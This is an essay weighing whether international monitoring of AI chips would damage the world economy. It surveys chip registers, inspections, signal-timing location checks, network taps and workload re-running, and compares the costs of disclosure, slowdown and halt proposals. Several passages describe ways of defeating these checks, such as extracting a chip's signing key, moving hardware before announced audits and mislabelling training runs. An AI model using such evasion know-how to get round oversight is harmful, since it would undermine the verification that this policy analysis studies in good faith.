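# Would International Monitoring of AI Computing Power Damage the Global Economy?

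## What monitoring AI computing power would involve

Under international monitoring of AI computing power, governments would track the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, so that each country could check whether the others were keeping to an agreement about AI. No such arrangement exists yet. Most of its supporters fear that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and they doubt that any country will hold back without good evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Critics answer that monitoring would seriously harm the world economy. The proposals they object to vary widely. Under the mildest, AI companies would submit a report about every two weeks, while the strictest would end the training of large new models.

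### Why governments could count the chips

"Compute" is the field's word for the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, high-performance processors built for AI work and housed by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and researchers measure other AI chips in "H100-equivalents" so that they can add them up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026.

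A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second at its peak, though training software typically achieves less than half of that. At 40% of peak, one chip would need about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand chips would need about a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to keep 10,000 H100s busy for two months, and the largest runs since then have been far bigger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months, and excludes smaller activity.

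AI chips are physical objects that very few factories can make, whereas anyone can copy software and data at almost no cost. A United Nations paper (2025) bases its case for monitoring on this difference. It argues that advanced AI needs computing power, that large concentrations of it are hard to hide, that inspectors can count it, and that few companies supply it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Buyers are also concentrated, with 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

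Outsiders can already make a rough count of AI chips without anyone's permission. Epoch AI uses company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports of big purchases to estimate how many AI chips exist and who owns them. It has also estimated how much compute five leading developers use. But earnings reports do not show which building a given chip is in or what it is computing.

### Ways of checking

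Monitoring here means collecting information on where AI chips are and what they are used for, without itself restricting that use. Verification means using that information, along with other evidence, to check whether parties to an agreement are following its rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as giving one party "greater confidence" that another is complying, typically by detecting violations. A limit is a rule that caps some use of compute, such as the size of a training run or the share of chips a company uses for research. A halt is a limit strict enough to stop the development of more capable general AI models.

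The least intrusive method is a register in which chip factories report what they make, buyers report what they buy, and owners report resales or ask permission for them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites, which are harder to spot than one large one.

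Inspection goes further, since it requires physical access. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips against the register and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, because it needs only access and no new technology. However, an owner who knows the date of a visit can move incriminating hardware beforehand. For this reason Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to a US bill that provides only for "periodic" audits and points to nuclear inspections as a better model. Satellites and spies can gather information without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classes these "national technical means" separately from methods that depend on access or on special hardware.

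Inspectors can do part of their job remotely by checking a chip's location. Trusted servers at known places send a signal to the chip, which returns a signed reply, and the servers time the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. Delays in real networks make the result less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Someone who extracts the secret key with which the chip signs its replies can also defeat the method by having another machine answer from an approved address while the chip is somewhere else.

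Location data cannot show whether a chip is being used to train a forbidden model, so companies would also have to disclose how they use their compute. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 7.3 million chip-hours available in a month, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 700,000 of them (again at 40% of peak). An inspector who could confirm what the chips were doing for more than about 90% of those hours would therefore rule out such a run at that site in that month. Unexplained hours add up across months and sites, however, so inspectors would have to account for a larger share of the hours than this example suggests.

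The most intrusive method tests whether a company's log of chip-hours is true. The checker picks a sample of the jobs in the log, runs them again on computers that both sides trust, and compares the results with the originals. If the company has logged a training run as customer service, the results should differ. Re-running a job requires the company's code, data and model, so both sides need a computing site secure enough to leak none of it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues would add devices outside the chips, such as taps on the cables between them and meters on the power supply, to check that the declared work accounts for all the activity. They also give weight to whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. These need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know a secret and how well they lie.

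Some of the monitoring tools in this literature are really limits on what owners can do with their chips. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of throttling the data connection around a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can still answer users' questions but cannot usefully join a larger training run. The cost of such a device should be counted with the cost of limits.

The technical methods are still at an early stage. In August 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot system for re-running work on a single rack of Nvidia chips, and a startup, Lucid Computing, was letting a government-funded team attack verification devices on its test racks. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based methods until much more research is done. *Recent work on AI workload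 verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's survey from December, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to turn back on. If that is right, monitoring with weak tools could cost the economy more than monitoring with better ones.

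### Disclosure, a slowdown and a halt

Three published proposals cover most of the range between watching and forbidding.

**Disclosure alone.** The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures" in November 2026. Lifland (2026) argues for them in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Dean and Larsen (2026) work out the procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each leading AI company would keep a database of the jobs its chips run, recording the chip-hours, chip type and user for each. It would then divide its chip-hours among several categories: serving customers, running safety filters, research that makes models more capable, other research, and idle time. It would publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about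 30 randomly drawn projects that it had classed as adding nothing to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result.

The scheme prohibits only false reports. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company developing AI at full speed, about two-thirds of compute goes to capabilities research and about a fifth to serving customers. The company could continue to divide its compute this way as long as it published the breakdown. Lifland wants limits to follow, and a second illustration shows capabilities research cut to 20% and customers receiving 51%. But disclosure can work without those limits, so the scheme is the clearest available example of monitoring alone.

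Lifland points out that a company could cheat either by misleading auditors about the chips they can see or by using chips they don't know about, so auditors need a complete inventory of chips as well as an accurate log of their use. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think further measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat.

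**A monitored slowdown.** The same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It is a scenario that includes a recommendation, "Plan A", in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence (AI that outdoes humans at everything) until 2040. AI development continues under a limit that rises over the years, and dozens of companies get the chance to catch up with the leaders.

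Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a sympathetic essay, lists the rules on chips. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would all register with their government and submit to inspection. Buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres would have to meet a high cybersecurity standard. Those that train models would also post basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database and be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run. Eventually the chips would carry software that either the United States or China could use to stop them.

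Plan A forbids training above the agreed ceiling, secret AI research and, after 2030, new "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Ordinary phones and laptops are exempt unless their production grows far beyond today's level. The plan therefore includes limits on AI development as well as nearly every monitoring method above. An estimate of its cost is of little use unless it's clear whether the figure covers the monitoring or the limits.

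**A halt with existing uses allowed.** The strictest of the three proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would try to bring in every country and would pressure those that stayed out.

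The draft treaty would regulate training runs by the amount of computation they use. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would train under supervision, using only methods the inspectors already know. Training above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated training computation for GPT-4, would be illegal. Governments would also ban research into better AI algorithms, with exceptions for narrow and safe uses such as self-driving cars. People could keep using the AI models that exist when the treaty takes effect. The restrictions would last until researchers had solved the safety problems, potentially for decades.

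Any collection of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. This limit, though very low compared with the leading companies' data centres, fits the thresholds, since 16 H100s running at 40% of peak would take less than three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. To find the chips already in circulation, governments would combine compulsory reporting with sales records, power-consumption data, surprise inspections and intelligence work. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

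A 6% error is tolerable for checking whether a company's research share has fallen from two-thirds to a fifth, but it would be too large for verifying MIRI's halt. In a fleet of a million H100-equivalents, the unexplained 6% could complete a forbidden run in about half a day. The halt needs far closer monitoring than the disclosure scheme because its limit on runs is so low. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a commentary on the treaty's clause about chip use, presents this monitoring as permissive, because the alternative would be to have no AI chips at all. It compares the arrangement with the nuclear inspections that let countries without nuclear weapons run reactors.

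### What exists in December 2026

American law so far deals mostly with AI companies' documents. California's SB 53, whose first year Ziosi and colleagues review in *Trust but Verify* (2026), is a transparency act for developers of the most advanced models. New York began registering large developers in November, but its register does not count chips. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must sign up by 1 January, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours (AI Policy Daily, *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*, 2026).

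Governments watch chips more closely when they cross a border. In January 2026 the Trump administration attached conditions to the sale of certain AI chips to China, including identity checks on customers and independent laboratory tests of each shipment, according to Astral Codex Ten. Location checks have moved more slowly. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring them but left the method and cost undecided, TimesLIVE (2025) reported. A bill called the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to be trackable, by inspection, company attestation or timed signals. The American chip industry's trade association has called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker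 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November the same article listed the bill among three that might go into the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills. Congress has yet to pass the package.

Without waiting for the vote, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (younger companies that rent out AI chips) to run its free location tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a chip's position from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers a little over 100,000 chips, probably around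 one per cent of the world's AI compute. Voltgrid News found no start date for the requirement. The tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's newer chips, which do not include the H100.

Nothing comparable exists between governments. In July 2026, senior figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for verifying a slowdown. Fortune (2026) attributed the request to the companies' fear that any company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Verified disclosures and MIRI's treaty are both still proposals. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and Plan A's timeline puts an American–Chinese deal in 2029 at the earliest.

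## The claim of economic damage and how to test it

No governments have yet agreed to monitor one another's compute, so nobody can observe the economic damage that critics predict. Only some of the critics' warnings are about monitoring, and even fewer are about the world economy. Chipmakers fear that tracked chips will put off foreign buyers, free-market writers expect expensive paperwork, and many opponents of Plan A object mainly to slowing AI down.

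### Who holds which position

The chip industry's main argument is about trust. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine confidence in American chips abroad. The statement gives no figure for the loss, and it objects to mechanisms on the chip itself although, as Rehman points out, the bill would let the Commerce Department accept audits instead. The trade group's strongest language was about a different bill, the GAIN AI Act, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said would "irreparably harm global demand for U.S. chips". That bill would have extended export controls, so the predicted harm would have come from a limit on sales.

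Nvidia raised a similar worry in August 2025, in a post in English and Chinese arguing that backdoors and kill switches in chips would be a "gift" to hackers. A week earlier, China's government had summoned the company over an American proposal to put tracking functions in exported chips (Taipei Times, 2025). The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out requiring a kill switch, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that locating a chip by timing a signal needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. This answers the technical objection, but foreign buyers who distrust the US government may avoid American chips whatever the bill contains. Shao (2026), in a law-journal note, accepts the bill's aims but thinks its vague wording and weak enforcement could hurt American chipmakers without protecting security.

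All of these warnings are about American companies. If a buyer switches from Nvidia to a Chinese supplier, Nvidia loses the whole sale, but the world economy loses only the difference in value between the chip the buyer wanted and the one it got.

*Compounding Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2024), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, makes a broader case against premature or overly restrictive AI rules, cautioning that they could stifle innovation. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes two critics of the plan who go further. Maxwell Tabarrok opposes "big sacrifices of property rights" without a much clearer picture of the risks and the solutions, and the writer Ramez Naam calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". Both objections concern liberty and political power, and neither man estimates an economic cost there.

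Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, denies the claim most firmly, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He guesses that the plan's chip rules would raise chip prices by "a few percent", and thinks they would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. The second figure is uncertain. A footnote gives Alexander's own estimate as a move from the 40th percentile to the 75th, a chip expert's as 20th to 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's as 60th to 97th. A ranking also doesn't measure the cost in money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group behind Plan A, told Semafor "We're not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario includes very fast economic growth. But growth written into a scenario doesn't measure what monitoring would cost.

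None of the objections above includes an estimate of the total harm. The closest is *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, also published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington. It used language models to estimate what firms would spend to comply with new California privacy rules and with an AI reporting rule proposed by the US Commerce Department. The models' estimates were consistently much higher than the official ones. Officials may estimate too low, but no firm had yet paid to comply with the proposed reporting rule, so there were no actual costs to check either estimate against. Compliance costs are also only one part of the harm that critics predict.

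### Four premises

To show that monitoring would damage the global economy, a critic has to establish four things:

1. Monitoring would cover an economically important share of the world's compute.
2. It would make that compute dearer, slower, later or less wanted.
3. The resulting loss would be large beside the world economy.
4. The loss would be due to the monitoring and not to the limits it enforces.

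Coverage depends on the proposal. Nvidia's location tool covers around one per cent of AI compute, while MIRI's treaty would cover nearly every AI data centre. Some critics expect coverage to spread. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten argues that AI chips are "omni-use" because they are optimised versions of hardware that billions of people own, whereas uranium enrichment is plainly industrial. Another predicts that chipmakers would design products just under any threshold, that these would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would then widen the rule to include them. Other readers reply that AI chips differ measurably from gaming chips and that laws often draw arbitrary lines.

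According to Alexander's essay, Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. Under the plan, restrictions on consumer hardware would be considered only if production were on course to reach about twice today's level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. Faster growth, perhaps because of AI itself, would bring that date forward. Until then, the economic effects of monitoring would fall mainly on data centres and the people who use them.

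The second premise covers several kinds of harm. Inspectors and paperwork make compute more expensive, monitoring devices may slow it down, and licences can delay it. Distrust makes buyers want it less. A forecast of chip prices alone would miss most of these harms. Alexander, for example, likens Plan A's rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspection. He reports that a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, but that doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and "occasional crippling shortages".

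Delay matters more for chips than for pills because chips lose value quickly. Alexander estimates that the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year, or about 3% a month. If a licence delays a delivery by a month, the buyer loses about as much as from a 3% price rise, plus the work the chips would have done in that month.

The third premise is very demanding. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. At the $40,000 that Alexander gives for an H100, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $800 billion, and a 3% price rise would add $24 billion, or 0.02% of one year's output. A loss of 1% of world output would be $1.2 trillion a year, more than the price of all those chips. Predictions that monitoring would do that much damage must therefore rest mainly on knock-on effects, such as a collapse in investment or slower growth across other industries.

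### Costs compared with what?

The fourth premise depends on attributable cost, the difference between costs with monitoring and costs without it. This is the standard way to measure the cost of any rule. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) explains that an analyst must compare the world with and without the regulation, and that nobody can observe both. The choice of baseline is therefore partly a matter of judgement. For example, forecasts of what it would cost American power plants to cut sulphur dioxide failed to account for about two million tons of cuts that would have happened anyway, largely because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship. Plan A's requirement that data centres resist cyberattack raises a similar question, since AI companies would pay for much of that security anyway to protect their models.

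NBC News reported in June 2026 that some American lawmakers had been reluctant to allow wider chip sales abroad because Chinese-owned subsidiaries might divert the chips to China. If a location check reassures the lawmakers, monitoring makes it possible to sell chips that would otherwise be barred from export.

Suppose, for illustration, that a seller makes $20,000 profit on each chip, that the check costs $100 a chip, and that 5% of customers refuse to buy a chip with tracking. The seller's average profit per intended sale is then 95% of $19,900, or $18,905. That is $1,095 less than under unrestricted export, but $18,905 more than under a ban. The seller is therefore better off on average with the check if the chance of a ban without it is above about 5.5%. This break-even point is close to the share of customers lost because the check itself costs little in this example.

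This reasoning holds only for sales the government might have blocked, but the text Rehman quotes would apply to covered chips exported to any foreign country. For a buyer in a closely allied country, where a ban was never likely, the full $1,095 is a cost of monitoring.

Monitored chips could keep serving users under MIRI's treaty, as Scher (2025) explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early draft. Without monitoring, other countries could not tell permitted work from forbidden work, and the safest rule would be to turn the chips off.

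Suppose AI data centres would produce 100 units of value a year with no agreement, 70 under an agreement with monitoring, and 10 under the same agreement without monitoring. The agreement with monitoring then costs 30 units, of which perhaps 2 pay for inspectors and equipment and 28 are the lost value of the training it forbids. But once countries have decided on the agreement, monitoring raises output from 10 to 70, a net gain of 60 units.

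Critics can reply that if rivals will not sign an agreement they cannot check, there would be no agreement without monitoring, and output would stay at 100. On this view, monitoring is responsible for the loss of all 30 units. This is a fair point, since some supporters of monitoring, including Lifland, do want limits to follow. The share of the loss assigned to monitoring should depend on how much it changes the chance of a limit. If monitoring raises that chance from 10% to 30%, a critic can add a fifth of the limit's cost, about 6 units, to the expected cost of monitoring, but must also credit monitoring with a fifth of whatever the limit achieves.

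That brings back the disagreement about how capable AI will become. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says in a comment that thezvi reproduces that he would join Plan A's detractors if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to its supporters if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He is confident of neither. thezvi, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. People who agree on what monitoring costs can still disagree about the limits, so it makes sense to add up the costs of monitoring and of the limits separately.

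### Which earlier regimes are fair comparisons

Both sides base arguments on the record of other inspection regimes. How relevant each one is to AI computing power depends on what its inspectors examine, how fast the inspected industry changes and how secret that industry's methods are.

Counting chips is easier than judging how people use them. A register of AI chips resembles a pharmacy's stock records or an inventory of nuclear material, so the costs of those systems may be a reasonable guide to what it would cost. Checking a company's log of chip-hours is closer to a financial audit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a harsher comparison, to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that had a built-in way for officials to read protected messages.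 A researcher revealed a serious flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip. This is useful evidence of how buyers treat hardware that a government can open, but weaker evidence about location checks, which reveal where a chip is and not what its owner is computing.

The nuclear comparison is also limited because AI chips become outdated faster than enrichment plants. An enrichment plant can run for decades, so a month's wait for an inspector is a small part of its life. The chips that fill a data centre lose about 3% of their value each month, so the same wait is expensive.

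The need to protect secrets affects the cost of inspection and whether anyone will accept it. Much of an AI company's value is in code and trained models that an inspector might copy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that under Plan A each country would have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence. Inspections of plants with commercial secrets, such as chemical plants, are therefore a better guide to the effects of monitoring AI computing power than inspections of shops.

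Scher adds that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas most AI development is in private hands. He also compares AI with the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that phased out chemicals called CFCs. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a year's sales and the other is a company's share value, and Scher puts the gap between the industries at only about thirtyfold. He cites these treaties to show that countries have done comparable things, but warns against concluding that doing so for AI would be easy.

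### How well regulators forecast costs

Economists have compared the forecast and actual costs of regulations, mostly American environmental and workplace-safety rules. The best-known study, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), examined 28 rules that had both a government forecast and a later assessment. It found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. In the working paper behind the study, a forecast counted as accurate if the actual cost came within 25% of it.

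One reason for the overestimates is that firms find cheaper methods once they have to. Industry at first put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150. The working paper also describes how carmakers replaced a CFC in air conditioners with a compound that nobody knew how to make commercially in 1986, when the government first estimated the cost of the phase-out. Monitoring devices, which are still at the pilot stage, could become cheaper in a similar way. But the paper warns that industry may find cheaper methods partly because its protests delay a rule and give it time, and a hurried AI agreement would leave little time.

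The other main reason total costs came in under forecast is that the rules achieved less than planned, sometimes because firms did not fully comply. For the two federal agencies that issued most of the rules, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as each ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as too high, and the lower totals came largely from this shortfall in results. As Harrington and colleagues put it, "Society pays less, and it gets less." A monitoring scheme could also cost less than forecast if companies hid some of their chips, but then it would fail at its purpose. A relevant example from the study's sample is the American programme of vehicle emissions inspections. The forecast slightly underestimated the cost of repairs and greatly overestimated how much the repairs would reduce emissions.

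These comparisons also leave out discouraged investment and slower innovation, the harms that matter most to the claim about the world economy, because the agencies' forecasts did not count them. The working paper cites two economy-wide models in which the long-run social cost of regulation is 30–50% higher than direct spending on compliance, but adds that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes.

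Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, doubts that the forecasts are biased. All ten surveys he reviewed found more overestimates than underestimates. In the largest, which the White House budget office published in 2005, the margin was small, with 16 of 40 rules costing less than forecast, 12 costing more and 12 costing about as much. He argues that unbiased forecasts could easily produce this pattern. If most rules are cheap and a few are extremely expensive, a forecast of the average cost will be too high for most rules.

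Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency forecasts 100, which is right on average. The ratio is 2 if the rule costs 50 and two-thirds if it costs 150, so the average ratio is 1⅓ and the agency seems to overestimate by a third. Simpson instead fitted a line predicting actual costs from forecasts, which should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 if forecasts are unbiased. He got a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −0.09, both within the margin of error of those values by a wide margin, but his 18 usable rules are too few to settle whether forecasts are biased. His more useful finding may be that individual forecasts missed widely, with ratios of forecast to actual cost ranging from 0.2 to 11.2.

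Later reviews have not changed the picture much. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) made 34 comparisons across nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) drew on 28 peer-reviewed studies that covered only 13 rules. The earlier working paper, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), noted that most such studies examine how firms complied and only some provide information about costs per unit.

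Industry's cost forecasts have been less accurate than the government's, at least for pollution and safety rules. Simpson describes a 1997 study of 12 such rules, based mainly on industry estimates, in which 11 of the forecasts were more than double the eventual cost. Companies that want to stop a rule have an incentive to exaggerate its cost. This is some reason to discount chipmakers' warnings, though it applies better to a dollar figure than to a prediction that customers will leave.

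Audits are an important exception. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American public companies assess their own financial controls and have an outside auditor vouch for the assessment. The disclosure scheme for AI compute would work similarly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, estimated that the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements would cost $91,000 per company. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, the agency almost lost its credibility over that figure.

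The SEC's estimate was for 383 hours of work per company and left out additional auditors' fees, according to the finance magazine CFO. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* reports a March 2005 survey that put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million. Internal work alone cost $1.34 million, nearly 15 times the SEC's figure, although the companies in the survey may have been larger than average. Companies had not exaggerated this time either, since their own forecast in January 2004 was only $1.94 million. The average cost then fell to $1.7 million in 2007, according to a survey by FEI, an association of finance executives. Companies in that survey said auditors had begun to focus on the riskiest areas and rely more on other people's work.

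Forecasts for compute audits could go wrong in the same way, because nobody yet knows how much checking an auditor will demand. If Alexander's forecast of a few percent meant 3%, and it was too low by the same factor of 15, chip prices would rise by 45%. That would have added $360 billion to the cost of all the AI chips in the world in May 2026, or about 0.3% of one year's world output. An increase that large would severely harm the AI industry and could cause the wider losses in investment and growth that none of these forecasts included.

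## Equipment, inspectors and lost computing speed

The Plan A team expects monitoring to cost less than Scott Alexander did when he guessed that all the plan's rules on chips, including registration and permission to resell, would together add a few percent to chip prices. The team's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed the plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the interview puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, "adding maybe 0.1–1%" to the cost of each new data centre. That figure covers only equipment, so it leaves out inspectors' wages and any computing speed lost to monitoring.

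### What the Plan A estimate assumes

Rodriguez and Cox give no breakdown. The AI Futures Project describes the engineering in a supplement on verification. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that the supplement deals first with data centres that do only "inference" (running finished models for users) and leaves checks on training for later. The supplement's main measures for these sites are recording network traffic, re-running samples of the work, slowing the links between racks of chips, and periodically wiping the racks' memory.

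The estimate is at least consistent with the size of the industry. At the H100's price, the world's AI chips would cost about $800 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts computing equipment at about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, with buildings and power making up the rest. At that ratio, the chips and the data centres that hold them would cost about $1.2 trillion. Between 0.1% and 1% of that is $1.2–12 billion, a range mostly in the single-digit billions.

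However, this figure covers the chips that existed in May 2026, and Plan A's deal comes in 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh expects about $10.3 trillion of investment in American AI data centres between 2025 and 2032. Equipping all of them would cost $10–103 billion at the same percentages. The bill would grow with the industry, which is why the word "initial" in the team's estimate is important.

The team also assumes that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. This lowers the cost per chip, since many thousands of chips at a large site can share cameras, recording devices and inspectors. The other 1% would be 200,000 H100-equivalents today. If their owners kept them in groups of 100, there would be 2,000 more sites to equip, or many chips to move. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the two governments moving chips to licensed data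 centres that the other side can inspect. A chip that takes a month to move and reinstall loses a twelfth of its year's work. It also loses about 3% of its value in that month, as it would have anyway.

Alexander expects the verification technology to take one or two years to get ready, and he has recommended grants to organisations that are building it. *Fides*, a paper on an open-source test version of one of the devices, reports how Amodo, which is building the pilot system for re-running work, rated the 17 pieces of engineering that the approach needs. Amodo rated only four as active and seven as not on track.

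If governments signed an agreement before the equipment was ready, the wait could cost more than the equipment. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million. At that rate, a delay would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt campus about $400 million a month. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of building such a campus at $41 billion, so the Plan A team's estimate of 0.1–1% for equipment comes to $41–410 million. A one-month delay would cost about as much as the top of that range.

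### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya describes how inspectors could use taps without reading a company's data. The tap records when each message passed and computes a "hash", a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes. It signs the hash and sends it to a log that the inspectors control, while the company keeps the message. If the inspectors later ask about that message, the company has to produce one that matches the hash, so it cannot invent an innocent record afterwards.

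The cost depends mainly on where the taps go. nacicankaya estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, while optical taps on the links inside would cost about 0.2–1.5%. For a $41 billion campus, that means less than $4.1 million for the outside cables and $82–615 million for the links inside. Taps inside cost more because the links carry far more traffic. Users' questions and the model's answers travel in and out of the building on a few optical fibres, whereas chips working on the same model exchange huge quantities of intermediate results.

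nacicankaya treats inner taps as a backup, in case a company hides information in the timing of its messages or in the technical fields that precede the content, and suggests starting them with random samples of the traffic. The outer taps should otherwise be enough, because every instruction to the chips and every result has to cross the edge. How much inspectors spend on inner taps depends on how determined a cheat they expect.

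The 0.2–1.5% figure covers optical links, but chips in the same rack mostly communicate over copper, and electrical signals are harder to split than light. A manufacturer would have to redesign the switch that joins the chips, or inspectors would have to insert a device that reads the signal and sends it on. Such a device now delays each signal by about 60 nanoseconds, and the delay would probably be longer on newer, faster links. nacicankaya expects either approach to be costly and to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

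These estimates come from someone who wants taps to be built, and no one has yet fitted taps to a whole AI campus. But parts of the technology are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange, for example, records trading traffic with similar devices. By nacicankaya's own standard, a practical system should cost less than 5% of the compute it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The upper estimate for inner taps meets the 5% target but not the 1% target.

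Other designs would put the monitoring closer to the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists several, including small added chips that monitor traffic to and from memory, and tamper-proof boxes around each processor. The cost of these designs would rise with the number of chips, while a tap at the edge of the building can serve every chip inside. Another advantage of taps is that engineers can add them to existing data centres.

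### Inspectors and auditors

The US government may soon have a better idea of how many sites inspectors would need to visit. On 27 November the Energy Information Administration, its energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data centre that draws one megawatt or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the expected number of filers at 1,400. Many of these data centres do ordinary computing, so fewer should have large stocks of AI chips.

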